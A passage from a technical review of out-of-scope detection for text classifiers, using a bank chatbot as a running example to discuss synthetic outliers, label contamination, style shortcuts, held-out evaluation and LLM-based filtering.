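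Target-informed generation is reasonable when the operator knows the target. A company that wants maths and programming tasks to skip its toxicity filter can ask for maths and programming outliers, and a bank that has already received mortgage questions can ask for more of them. However, the near-scope results look worse given that the prompt named the right kind of text. The detector still missed about 10% of film reviews, compared with almost none after training on real reviews. An operator who has to guess the kind of novelty should not expect to do better.

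It is unclear how much the target information contributed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, giving the generator the true names of the withheld categories raised the average AUROC by only 1.2 points, which suggests that good guesses can replace the true names. But their prompts revealed only a name, and GPT-J often failed to write about the category it was given. Abbas and colleagues used a much stronger model, and their prompts also specified topics, format and level of difficulty.

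In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues did test detectors on a kind of text missing from the generated outliers. With Civil Comments in scope, they trained one detector on generated outliers that imitate ToxiGen, a second on those plus generated maths problems, and a third on both plus generated programming problems. They tested each detector on all three kinds of text, separately and together. The second detector missed none of the real programming problems, although it had trained on no code. Adding more kinds of generated outlier also brought the detectors closer to equivalent detectors trained on real outliers.

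This supports the argument that varied outliers teach a detector something general about what is in scope. The test was also nontrivial, because the best existing score missed about 81% of the same programming problems. Still, code is very different from comments on a news website, and it shares numbers, symbols and worked solutions with the maths outliers. They did not run the harder test, with film reviews as the missing kind. The bank needs to catch mortgage questions after training on requests for foreign currency, which is closer to that harder test than to catching code after training on maths.

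## When synthetic outliers carry the wrong label or a telltale style

Unsupported banking requests are more useful than recipes for training a bank's detector, but they are harder to label. A language model prompted for questions about services the bank doesn't offer will sometimes write about services it does offer. This puts in-scope text among the training outliers, a problem called contamination. It happens more often when the prompt asks for text closer to the detector's scope. A model asked for recipes, for example, will hardly ever write a PIN request.

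Generated outliers can also differ from supported requests in style, whether they are close to the supported scope or far from it. If customers wrote all the supported requests and one language model wrote all the outliers, the detector may learn a style shortcut, which is a surface feature, such as length or the generator's phrasing, that separates the two sets but is unrelated to scope.

### Contamination that lands on one service

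Suppose a bank trains a binary detector with equal weight on supported requests and outliers, but 20% of the outliers are really supported requests. The ideal detector gives a text x the in-scope probability p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + p_aux(x)], where p_in and p_aux are the densities of the supported requests and the outliers. If the mislabelled requests have the same mix of services as the correctly labelled ones, the outlier density at any supported request is 0.2 times the in-scope density. The request's in-scope probability then falls from 1 to 1 / 1.2, or about 0.83, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 still accepts it.

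Now suppose all the mislabelled requests are fraud reports, and fraud reports make up 2% of supported requests. Among fraud reports, outliers are 0.2 / 0.02 = 10 times as dense as in-scope text. The ideal in-scope probability of a fraud report is therefore 1 / 11, or about 0.09, so the detector rejects fraud reports. Every other supported request keeps a probability of 1. The detector still accepts 98% of supported requests, but if 10,000 arrive in a day, the bank turns away 200 customers who are trying to report fraud.

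If a fraction c of the outliers are requests for a service that makes up a share s of supported requests, their ideal in-scope probability is s / (s + c). The detector rejects them once c exceeds s, so contamination of just over 2% would make it reject the fraud reports.

Generated contamination is likely to be concentrated like this, because the method of Xu and colleagues generates a separate batch of outliers for each invented category name. If one of 50 names invented for a bank is "dispute a card payment", most of the messages in that batch will be fraud reports, and they will make up about 2% of all outliers.

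The usual measures may not show the damage. A threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests can reject every fraud report and another 3% of supported requests. The ideal detector's AUROC stays at 100%, because a fraud report with an in-scope probability of 0.09 still ranks as less novel than a mortgage question with a probability of 0. The bank therefore has to count false alarms separately for each service. In a real network, the damage would probably also spread to similar requests, such as questions about recent transactions.

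### Checking the labels

Some wrong labels come from prompts that tell the model what to avoid but not what to write. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024), which builds tests for intent classifiers, prompted GPT-4 to negate "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" and got "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which belongs to the same category. The researchers then wrote a few negated intents by hand for each original one, and had GPT-4 rewrite the request to fit one of those. A bank could prompt for "a request to cancel a cheque" instead of "a cheque request we don't support". Someone who knows the bank's services can check a page of such targets much faster than thousands of messages, although the model's messages may still not match their targets.

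Many routine filters do not test for contamination. The filters Abbas and colleagues used test a text's quality and length but not whether it is in scope, so contamination may have contributed to their loss of accuracy on the hardest BeaverTails split.

The bank could use its own classifier to discard any outlier confidently assigned to a supported service. This would remove many stray PIN requests, but it would also remove the mortgage questions that the classifier misclassifies as questions about interest rates, and those are the outliers the bank most needs.

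A second language model may do better because it can be given a definition of what is in scope. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) used one for a related task, grading the urgency of cancer patients' queries. The search logs of a Czech cancer centre contained only 28 queries of the highest medical urgency and two of the highest psychological urgency, so the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrite ordinary queries as more urgent ones. GPT-5.4 mini then graded each rewrite without access to the intended grade. The researchers kept only the rewrites whose two grades matched, which were 94% of those for medical urgency and 90% of those for psychological urgency.

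A drawback of this kind of check is that agreement between models favours clear cases. The test queries in the same study included synthetic ones that had passed a similar check. Two open-weight language models scored 0.94 to 0.99 for agreement with the oncologists on these queries and 0.64 to 0.89 on real ones, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. The check may have removed ambiguous queries, but the synthetic queries also supplied most of the highest grades, which are probably easier to recognise. For the bank, a second model might keep "do you sell mortgages?" and discard "what would I pay over 30 years?"

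Human review avoids mistakes that two models share, but the reviewer must know every supported category. Larson and colleagues found that almost a third of the queries people wrote for out-of-scope prompts were in scope, and only someone with that knowledge could tell. An oncologist reviewed the synthetic queries in *CG-Probes* and accepted nearly all of them, but that review was for clinical plausibility, and a plausible query can still have the wrong label.

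In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) made generated text more varied by discouraging the model from repeating common wording and by sampling less likely words, but this often made the texts or their labels less accurate. They then tested two kinds of human correction. Correcting the labels improved the classifiers trained on the data, but removing texts that fell outside the domain or fitted none of the labels did not.

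They trained ordinary classifiers, where an out-of-scope text is a stray example rather than the thing to be detected, so the result doesn't show that a bank can skip the check. But it does suggest that a reviewer who finds a fraud report among the outliers should relabel it as supported instead of deleting it. Relabeling removes the contamination and gives the detector a machine-written in-scope example, which makes authorship a slightly less reliable clue.

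### Requests that only the bank can label

Some messages can't be labeled from their text alone. Lakara and colleagues point out that a financial chatbot needs different topic limits from a creative-writing one, and that a bank may forbid its chatbot to give financial advice. "Should I pay off my card or start saving?" is then novel text at that bank but may be in scope at another. A filter that reads only the message must give the same answer at both. If the correct labels differ and both banks receive the question equally often, the filter will be wrong on it half the time, however capable it is.

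The filter therefore needs the bank's policy as well as the message. The filters built by Chua's and Zaera's groups receive both, in different forms. But the policy helps only if it covers the case. A bank that forbids "financial advice" may not have decided whether that includes explaining the difference between two savings accounts.

Disagreement between reviewers can reveal such gaps. Two oncologists graded 200 queries for Řeháček and colleagues and disagreed 101 times on the scale for topic sensitivity. In 100 of those cases, they disagreed about whether an acute physical emergency made the topic highly sensitive. The researchers settled these cases with a single rule that urgency alone did not make a topic highly sensitive. A third oncologist would have added another opinion without supplying the rule missing from the grading instructions. A bank whose reviewers disagree about savings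 questions should likewise decide what the assistant may answer before it takes a majority vote. Until it has a rule, it can leave those messages out of both training sets.

### What gives generated text away

Even correctly labeled synthetic outliers can differ from real customer messages in style. A customer might type "need to change my pin", while a model writes "Could you please tell me which mortgage rates you currently offer?" A detector can separate many such examples by the phrase "could you please". It would then wrongly accept "whats ur mortgage rate" and wrongly reject a polite request to change a PIN.

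Researchers had measured several such differences before 2025. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that generated text tended to be about twice as long as human text, with a more limited vocabulary, and was more formal and better organised. *Under the Surface* (2024) also found it more formal, with discourse patterns that varied less across domains. Some classifiers trained only on generated text did worse the more that text differed from human text. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports that classifiers for detecting generated text are very sensitive to adverbs, sentence length and readability, and overfit to punctuation and whitespace.

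Newer models and better prompts may have reduced some of these differences, but generated text remained easy to recognise in a recent test. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier identified with 98.7% accuracy which of seven generators had written a text. After another round of rewriting that changed the style, a transformer trained for the same task was 9.4% accurate, below the 14% expected from guessing. But a classifier based on weighted word counts still separated generated from human text with an AUROC above 99.99% after every kind of rewriting. The human texts matched the generated ones in register but not in task, so differences in subject matter may have helped this classifier. Even so, rewriting that hides which model wrote the outliers can evidently leave them recognisable as generated text.

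A visible difference between supported requests and outliers gives a detector a possible shortcut, but the detector may not use it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) makes this distinction for multiple-choice questions in which the correct option comes from an original document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The study trains simple classifiers to recognise the generated options from five numbers that don't depend on meaning, including the share of rare words and how much word and sentence length vary. A bank could run the same test on its supported requests and outliers. Those features offer no shortcut if the classifiers can't use them to separate the two sets. Otherwise, the bank still has to find out whether its detector uses them.

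### Too little variety

Outliers from one model may also resemble each other too closely. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine distance between the internal representations of texts, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. The average distance was 0.30 between two generated texts, 0.47 between two human texts and 1.60 between a generated text and a human one, though their encoder's contrastive training may have exaggerated the last figure. On a second collection, with text altered to evade detection, the distances were 0.19 between generated texts, 0.87 between human texts and 0.79 across the two groups.

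These distances suggest that a thousand generated outliers may be less varied than a thousand messages from customers. But they come from text on many subjects, so they don't show how varied a model's mortgage questions would be.

Zeng and colleagues prove a theorem about detectors of generated text that also applies to novelty detectors. Let q be the share of outliers in the training data, and let D be the chi-squared divergence of the training outliers from real novel text, which grows as the outliers crowd into a smaller part of it. When D is large, then for any Δ there is a detector whose training loss is within Δ of the best possible, but whose loss in use exceeds the best possible by more than

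0.9 × q × (D + 1) × Δ

Suppose the outliers evenly cover 2% of the novel text a bank will receive, and that none of this text could pass for a supported request. Then D + 1 is 1 / 0.02, or 50. With q = 0.5, the theorem proves that there is a detector whose excess loss in use is more than 22 times Δ. It doesn't prove that training will find this detector, but it does show that a detector with a good training score can do much worse in use.

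Abbas and colleagues view the variety of generated outliers more favourably. They plotted their data on a two-dimensional map of sentence representations and describe the generated outliers as forming more general clusters than the real ones, with a broader boundary around the in-scope text. The map is weak evidence of variety because it flattens the representations to two dimensions. The real outliers also came from collections with a narrow purpose, such as school maths, so generated text could easily be more varied.

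Prompting in stages can add variety. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* generates requests that only imply what the customer wants by first having a model list ten scenarios for each intent, with different roles and situations. For mortgages, the list might include a couple buying a first home, a landlord, and someone whose fixed rate is about to end. The last customer might write "my deal runs out in June, what can you do for me?", which doesn't mention a mortgage. Such messages are also easier to mislabel, since the deal could be a savings deal, so the added variety makes the labels less reliable, the same trade-off that Chung and colleagues found.

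### Did the detectors learn the source?

Lakara and colleagues trained a filter for a JPMorgan chatbot using only generated messages as off-topic examples and only real messages as on-topic ones, so topic was completely confounded with whether a message was generated. A filter that had learned to recognise generated text would accept all real messages, whatever their topic. The version trained on outliers from a single prompt came close to doing this, while the version trained on outliers rewritten to look real did much better.

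A style shortcut would produce this pattern. The researchers also included generated data in the validation set they used to choose the final version of each filter, so they could have favoured a version that relied on style. But rewriting the prompt may also have brought the outliers' topics closer to what customers ask. Testing the first filter on new messages from the single prompt would help explain the pattern. If the filter caught nearly all of them, it had learned to recognise something that real off-topic messages lack, though that could be style or topic.

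The same problem may have affected the near-scope BeaverTails tests run by Abbas and colleagues. The novel answers in these tests come from the same collection as the in-scope ones, so they should share much of its style. A detector could learn to separate Llama 3's outliers from BeaverTails text by style during training, but this would not help it in the test. A detector trained on real outliers from BeaverTails could not use this shortcut. This could help explain why the detectors trained on generated outliers missed more novel text on both tests, but so could poorly chosen topics.

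On ToxiGen, the shortcut would instead help, because a language model wrote the statements and a detector that had only learned to recognise generated text might catch them. The film reviews are a better test because people wrote them. The detector caught most of those, so it can't have relied on machine authorship alone. The same is true of the detectors that Xu and colleagues trained, because they improved on real text from withheld categories.

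*CG-Probes* contains a clearer case of a model learning the wrong difference, though that difference was topic, not authorship. To find a direction that represents urgency, Řeháček and colleagues mostly subtracted the representation of an ordinary query from that of an urgent query on the same topic, which largely cancelled out the topic. They had no matched pairs for topic sensitivity, and compared 82% of the sensitive queries with the average administrative query. The resulting score mainly separated medical questions from administrative ones. Topic accounted for 81% of the variation in that score, compared with 12% in the medical urgency score and 22% in the psychological urgency score.

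The matched pairs could have introduced their own style shortcut, because many of them pair a real query with a generated rewrite. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they prompted the generator to keep each query's length and register. It is somewhat reassuring that the medical-urgency score agreed with the oncologists about equally well on synthetic and real queries (0.63 and 0.65).

### Controls for style

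Each of these controls changes one feature of the data that a style shortcut might depend on.

| Control | Result that would suggest a shortcut | Who ran it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outlier generator paraphrase supported requests | Paraphrases get higher novelty scores than the originals | Chua and colleagues, who generated both kinds of training message |
| Test on human-written novelties | More misses than on generated novelties of the same kind | Xu and colleagues; Lakara and colleagues; Abbas and colleagues on some tests |
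| Test on outliers from another generator | More misses than on the first generator's outliers | Chua and colleagues |
| Match length and format | AUROC falls toward 50% | Saghir, for detectors trained without outliers |

The first and most direct control is to have the outlier generator paraphrase supported requests. If a bank's detector accepts "need to change my pin" but rejects a faithful paraphrase, it is reacting to the wording, because the request is the same. Adding such paraphrases to the supported training set would also make the generator's style less useful for spotting outliers. Neither Abbas and colleagues nor Lakara and colleagues describe such a test. Chua's group generated both kinds of message, so the filter could not separate them by authorship, but it never saw how real customers write. A bank could avoid this by keeping the real requests alongside their paraphrases, after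 checking that the paraphrases still ask for the same service.

Testing a detector on human-written novelties shows whether it works on the text it is meant to catch, but not why it might do poorly. Human-written and generated novelties need to cover matching topics to be compared. Otherwise the detector may do worse on the human-written messages because their subjects are harder.

Testing a detector on text from a second generator can reveal whether it relies on patterns specific to one model. *CG-Probes* therefore used Gemini to write the training queries and a GPT-family model to select the test queries. But a detector could pass this test and still depend on machine authorship if generated texts share features that human texts lack, as the word-count result in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* suggests.

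Text length can have a large effect on AUROC even without generated text. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) grouped texts by length and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each group. One novelty score's AUROC fell from 91.9% to 53.0% on spam messages and from 83.6% to 45.5% on attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. Another score fell only from 89.0% to 82.8% on spam, and a third rose from 52.8% to 80.5%.

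Matching also changes which texts are in the test. In one of Saghir's analyses, only 30% of the spam data remained, so the lower figures apply only to messages of overlapping length, not to spam in general. Length can also be a relevant clue, because unsupported requests might be longer if customers need more words to explain an unusual problem. The bank would need to compare the lengths of real supported and real novel messages before treating length as a shortcut.

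Larson and colleagues had matched style when collecting their queries. They used the same crowdsourcing method for supported and out-of-scope queries, put everything in lower case and removed punctuation at the ends of sentences. They also kept all of a worker's supported queries in the same training, validation or test set, so a classifier couldn't benefit from memorising that worker's habits. They split the out-of-scope queries by prompt instead. A bank that generates outliers could likewise reserve some prompts for testing.

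When a bank doesn't know which feature to suspect, a language model can propose candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) has a model read small batches of training text without labels and propose surface patterns that recur but aren't needed for the task. Each pattern comes with a short program that checks whether a text contains it. A separate model then edits texts to test whether the classifier relies on the pattern. For the bank, the pattern might be "contains 'could you please'", and the edit would add those words to a supported PIN request. If the edited request scores above the threshold, the detector is using the shortcut and will reject some customers' supported requests because of polite wording.

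## Testing detectors on novelties their training did not anticipate

Suppose the bank prompts a language model for 1,000 mortgage questions, trains its detector on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. Even though no question appears in both sets, a high score would only mean that the detector recognises mortgage questions from that language model. The bank would still know very little about how the detector handles a customer's request to close a dead relative's account.

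Tests of this kind can be extremely easy. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts, one of the simplest text classifiers there is, to separate in-scope text from novel text. They gave it 80% of the test data and tested it on the remaining 20%. On all twelve pairs of datasets with a background shift, its AUROC was at least 96.7%. It separated film reviews from business reviews with an AUROC of 99.8%, where maximum softmax probability had managed 58%. They call this classifier an oracle and use it only to estimate how well a detector could do. But any experiment that trains on one part of a novel collection and tests on another part measures much the same thing. (The oracle did worst on withheld news categories, where its 72.0% was below the 78.9% of maximum softmax probability. Word counts probably miss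 most of what separates one kind of news from another.)

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a stricter test for image detectors that uses three datasets. They fitted a detector with in-scope pictures and one set of outliers, tested it on a different set of outliers, rotated through every combination and averaged the results. Detectors looked better when the same outlier set was used for fitting and testing, because a detector can overfit to the difference between two particular datasets. They assumed that learning a reliable "none of these" category isn't viable in practice. The experiment doesn't settle this, because each detector was fitted with only one outlier dataset at a time, and the main defence of outlier exposure is that its training outliers are varied.

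### Leaving out one kind at a time

An operator with several kinds of outlier can use a held-out-type test. The bank lists the kinds of novelty it can think of, say recipes, insurance, mortgages, money transfers and tax advice, and collects examples of each. It trains a detector on four of these, sets the threshold using supported messages alone, and measures what share of the fifth kind the detector catches. It repeats this until it has left out every kind once. If there are M kinds and d_k is the share of kind k caught by the detector that never trained on it, the bank reports two numbers:

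average = (d₁ + … + d_M) / M

worst = the smallest of d₁ to d_M

These detectors are used only for the test. The detector that goes into service trains on all five kinds, so the results may slightly understate how well it will work, since each test detector had one kind fewer to learn from. The results may also overstate it, because somebody at the bank thought of all five kinds, and customers will send things that nobody thought of.

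A detector can score well on average across novelties and still do poorly on one of them. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) trained detectors on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images and tested them on milder versions of the same corruption. The paper calls this a much easier setting for outlier exposure than training on unrelated images. AUROC averaged 89% across corruption types but was 65% on the worst one.

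The held-out kind has to be far enough from the kinds used in training. If the bank leaves out mortgages but trains on personal loans, it is still training on borrowing, so it should hold out both together. If one language model wrote all five kinds, a detector could also pass every round by recognising the model's style, so the test examples should come from people where possible.

The worst result also needs care because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a detector truly catches 80% of every kind, its measured catch rates on 50 messages per kind will vary by about 6 points by chance, and the lowest of the five will typically be around 73%. The bank should collect fresh examples of the worst kind and test again before drawing conclusions. It should also run a detector trained without outliers on each kind at the same false alarm rate, which is the comparison behind Ye and colleagues'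 relative scoring bias.

Some kinds of novelty are so simple that any detector should catch them. *In or Out?* (2023) tests image detectors on 17 of these, such as pictures of a single colour, and counts a test as failed when the detector misses more than 10% of the pictures. It recommends reporting the number of failed tests alongside the main result. Some detectors mostly passed the single-colour test but failed completely on plain black pictures.

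A repeated sentence would be a good test for text detectors. Arora and colleagues took pairs of sentences from an inference task and added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each. They then tried to tell these from ordinary pairs by how improbable each word was under a language model. The AUROC was 19.6%, far worse than guessing, because repetition makes the next word easy to predict. A bank that uses this score might accept any message a customer pastes five times.

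Held-out tests can also compare sources of training outliers. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with three outlier sets and tested them on a fourth, unseen set. A near-scope set designed for CIFAR-100 helped most and house numbers helped least, although all three were better than no outliers. The nearest equivalent for text is the test in which Abbas and colleagues left programming problems out of the generated outliers, but programming problems are far from scope.

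### How test knowledge leaks through validation

Information about the test can improve a detector's results even if the detector never trains on the kind of novelty in the test. Somebody has to choose λ, the threshold, the prompts and when to stop training. Choosing whatever gives the best result on mortgage questions tunes the detector to those questions.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues varied λ, the results for CIFAR-10 barely changed, but for CIFAR-100 a value that was too small made the detector much worse at spotting house numbers and noise, which are normally fairly easy to detect. A researcher who chose λ by how well it detected house numbers would avoid this problem, but an operator who had never seen a house number might not. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend λ = 1 as a default, and using a fixed default avoids the leak.

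Information about the test novelties can leak into a detector's threshold in less obvious ways. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that trains text classifiers automatically and can add a novelty detector without any real outliers. To tune the detector's threshold, the library generates strings of random letters that imitate words. Gibberish is also one of the three kinds of novel text in its tests, which appear in equal proportions. If the tested version used the library's normal procedure, its threshold was tuned on text resembling a third of the test novelties, though that third was the easiest to detect.

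*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) argues that researchers have largely neglected this problem. They often tune detectors on real novel text from the benchmark, or have an expert choose the settings for each application. Some methods simulate novel examples, for instance by altering in-scope ones, but someone must decide how much to alter them, and test results vary considerably with that choice.

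Prompts can also leak information about the test. Abbas and colleagues' prompts named the kinds of text in the test, which is the main objection to their results. Xu and colleagues checked whether their language model had memorised the test data, which is a different problem. Their generated outliers shared fewer word sequences with the test set than real text from the withheld categories did, so copying is an unlikely explanation for their results. If a prompt asked for mortgage questions because the test contained some, this check wouldn't catch it, since the model could write entirely new questions.

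Even a prompt that doesn't mention the novel text can be tuned to it. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, gave language models a list of supported categories and asked which one, if any, a message belonged to. Llama 2 70B detected between 28% and 49% of novel messages, depending on which of five versions of the instructions it received. An experimenter who picked the version that scored best on the test set would overstate how well an operator could expect the method to work.

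The bank can avoid most of this by holding out a second kind of novelty for validation. To test on mortgages, it trains on three of the other four kinds and chooses λ on the fourth, repeating this until each of the four has been used for validation. With five kinds, there are ten ways to leave out two, so each value of λ requires ten training runs, plus five final runs with the chosen values. This is practical for a small classifier. The person who writes the prompts should also work from the bank's list of services, without seeing the test messages.

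### Two invented detectors

The following figures are invented. Detector A trained on encyclopedia text, and detector B trained on generated near-scope requests. Their thresholds give the same false alarm rate. Near-topic requests are questions about things like mortgages, and unsupported actions are requests for something the assistant can't do, such as freezing an account.

| Kind of novel message | Caught by A | Caught by B | Share of novel messages, bank 1 | Share of novel messages, bank 2 |
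|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 98% | 85% | 80% | 20% |
| Near-topic requests | 60% | 88% | 15% | 40% |
| Unsupported actions | 30% | 75% | 5% | 40% |

At bank 1, A catches 0.80 × 98 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 30 = 88.9% of novel messages and B catches 85.0%. At bank 2, A catches 55.6% and B catches 82.2%. The detectors are the same at both banks, but a paper that tested on one bank's mixture and published only the average would lead the other bank to choose the wrong detector. If the paper published the three rates separately, each bank could calculate the average for its own customers. If the other two kinds are equally common, A catches more than B only when unrelated text makes up more than about 74% of novel messages.

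A bank that doesn't know its mixture could compare the detectors on the worst kind, where B leads by 75% to 30%. Choosing B is cautious but may be wrong for bank 1, which would miss about four more novel messages in every hundred.

When novel text is rare, a small difference in false alarm rates can outweigh a large difference in detection rates. Suppose bank 2 receives 10,000 supported messages and 200 novel ones in a day. B catches about 164 of the novel messages and A catches 111, a difference of 53. Now suppose B's false alarm rate is 6% and A's is 5%, which is plausible because B trained on outliers close to supported requests. B then turns away 100 more customers who asked for something the bank offers, so it is the better detector only if a miss harms the bank nearly twice as much as a false alarm.

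### What recent benchmarks separate

*OffTopicEval* provides a real example of a misleading average. It gave language models the instructions for 21 assistants, then tested them on general-knowledge questions far outside the assistant's scope and on the same questions rewritten to look like requests the assistant should handle. The table shows results for three of the models on English text. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions accepted and the average of the refusal rates on the two sets of out-of-scope questions.

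| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain unrelated questions refused | Rewritten questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |

Qwen and Mistral have similar combined scores, but they would behave very differently at the bank. Mistral would refuse about 2,700 of 10,000 supported messages, and Qwen fewer than 100. Qwen would answer most of the rewritten questions. (The paper's introduction says that three of the large models fail on 70.72% of these questions on average. Its own table gives 83%, and 70.72 is the increase over the plain questions.)

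The rewritten questions are an unusual kind of novelty because they are worded like in-scope text but ask for something unrelated to the assistant's job. Ordinary customers would rarely write them, so these refusal rates are poor estimates of how often the models would refuse an honest question about mortgages.

Arshinov and colleagues classify novelties by distance, but they test on a mix of withheld categories, requests from another dataset and gibberish, and report a single F1 for all the novel text. Training on labelled outliers of these same kinds lowered that F1 from 43% to 36% on Banking77 and also lowered it on two of the three other datasets. This surprising result can't be explained from the pooled score. The outliers may have made withheld categories harder to detect or caused more false alarms. The test contains only about as many novel texts as one of the larger supported categories,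 so even a low false alarm rate would lower F1 sharply.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which looks for signs of novelty in a language model's internal activations, reports results separately for far-from-scope and near-scope text. It uses newsgroup posts against other datasets for the first and withheld categories of a single dataset for the second. Near-scope detection was substantially harder because requests of different types activated many of the same features inside the model, which left much less to distinguish them.

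### Detectors that need no outliers

A detector can work without training outliers by measuring how far a message lies from the in-scope ones. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, did this with pretrained RoBERTa, without fine-tuning it. They convert the in-scope texts and the new message into vectors, and use the distance from the new message to its k-th nearest in-scope neighbour as the novelty score. The table compares this with the same score computed from a RoBERTa fine-tuned to classify the in-scope text. It gives the share of novel text missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-scope text.

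| In scope | Novel text | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 0% | 24.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0% | 41.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| News | Withheld news categories | 84.5% | 46.5% |

This is about as good as a detector can get on text from another domain, and it required no outliers or training. An operator who only needs to detect such text, like recipes or maths homework, may have no reason to generate outliers.

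The same property makes the method fail on withheld categories. Pretraining places all text from one domain in a single cluster, so a news story from an unfamiliar category lands among the familiar ones. A mortgage question would presumably land among the bank's supported requests too. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into one per category, which leaves gaps where near-scope text can be detected, but it makes text from other domains harder to detect. A bank could run both versions and reject a message if either score is high. It would have to raise both thresholds, because two detectors that each reject 5% of supported messages could together reject almost 10%.

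Other methods train on in-scope text but still use no outliers. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, score a message by how well a language model predicts its words. A pretrained model may predict novel text well because its training data included similar text, so they train a new model from scratch on in-scope text alone, with a fine-tuned GPT-2 as its teacher. It reached an AUROC of 92.5% on CLINC150, compared with 89.8% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 alone. The method doesn't need category labels, but labels seem to help, since Kim and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained with labels but no outliers, reached 96.8% on CLINC150.

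*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses a likelihood ratio as its main baseline, dividing a text's probability under a language model adapted to in-scope text by its probability under the original model. This needs no labels or collected outliers, but it fits the density-ratio account of outlier exposure. The original model supplies the outlier density, so its pretraining text in effect serves as the outliers.

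Methods that train without outliers have done well on near-scope banking requests. Wang, He and colleagues report that UniNL reached an F1 of 73.3% on novel requests when three quarters of Banking77's categories were in scope. UniNL trains a small pretrained model on supported requests and scores a message by its nearest neighbours. Zhan and colleagues' method, which trains on mixtures and open-domain sentences as outliers, reached 60.7% in the same setting. The withheld categories may have differed, and Zhan and colleagues' outliers came from 2021 methods, so a modern generator might do better. Xu and colleagues found that generated outliers improved near-scope detection on news, questions and emotions, but they did not test on banking requests or compare with UniNL.

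### Giving a language model the list of services

An operator can also give a large language model the list of supported services and ask whether a message fits any of them. Wang, He and colleagues tried this with the March 2023 GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The next table compares it with UniNL on Banking77. ChatGPT received only the names of the supported categories.

| Categories in scope | Novel requests caught, ChatGPT | Novel requests caught, UniNL | Supported requests labelled correctly, ChatGPT | Supported requests labelled correctly, UniNL |
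|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39.1% | 93.0% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 22.2% | 78.2% | 71.3% | 84.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 85.7% | 62.9% | 81.8% |

When ChatGPT missed a novel request, it usually forced the request into a supported category. For example, it put a question about whether a top-up had been cancelled into the category for top-up charges. Longer lists of supported categories contained more that looked close enough.

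This approach is much better suited to a bank with ten services. In another experiment, ChatGPT received the names of ten supported categories and five examples of each. It caught 79.5% of novel requests and labelled 89.8% of supported ones correctly, while UniNL caught 89.1% but labelled only 74.6% correctly. If a bank received 10,000 supported messages and 200 novel ones a day, ChatGPT would miss about 19 more novel messages than UniNL but label about 1,500 more supported ones correctly. With 40 categories, the two labelled supported requests equally well, but ChatGPT caught only 32.8% of novel ones, compared with 77.3% for UniNL.

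These models are now old, and a newer one handled a long list of categories. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of all 150 CLINC150 categories and compared it with a RoBERTa classifier whose training data included out-of-scope queries.

| Measure | RoBERTa trained with outliers | Claude Haiku 4.5, asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Novel queries caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
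| F1 on novel queries | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Supported queries labelled correctly | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Typical time per query | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Cost per 1,000 queries | No marginal cost | $0.25 |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the language model is far better at recognising novel queries, but the two systems had very different false alarm rates. The reported recall and F1 imply that RoBERTa rejected about 11 of the 4,500 supported queries (0.2%) and Claude rejected about 158 (3.5%). RoBERTa would catch more novel queries if it rejected as many supported ones as Claude did. Kim and colleagues' RoBERTa had an AUROC of about 97% on this dataset, so a lower threshold for rejection could plausibly close much of the gap. Rodrigues and Vas don't report a comparison at equal false alarm rates.

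At the measured rates, the bank would get about 1,110 wrong outcomes a day from Claude and about 480 from RoBERTa, counting misses, false alarms and wrong categories. RoBERTa's total is lower because only about 2% of the messages are novel, and the order would reverse if a third of them were.

CLINC150's out-of-scope queries also vary in how far they are from the supported scope, so the 85.6% doesn't measure performance on near-scope queries alone. The evidence from real bank messages is less encouraging. In Lakara and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 was given written instructions about the permitted topics and caught almost none of the off-topic messages. A list of named services may be easier to apply than a description of topics, and the quality of the instructions probably matters a great deal.

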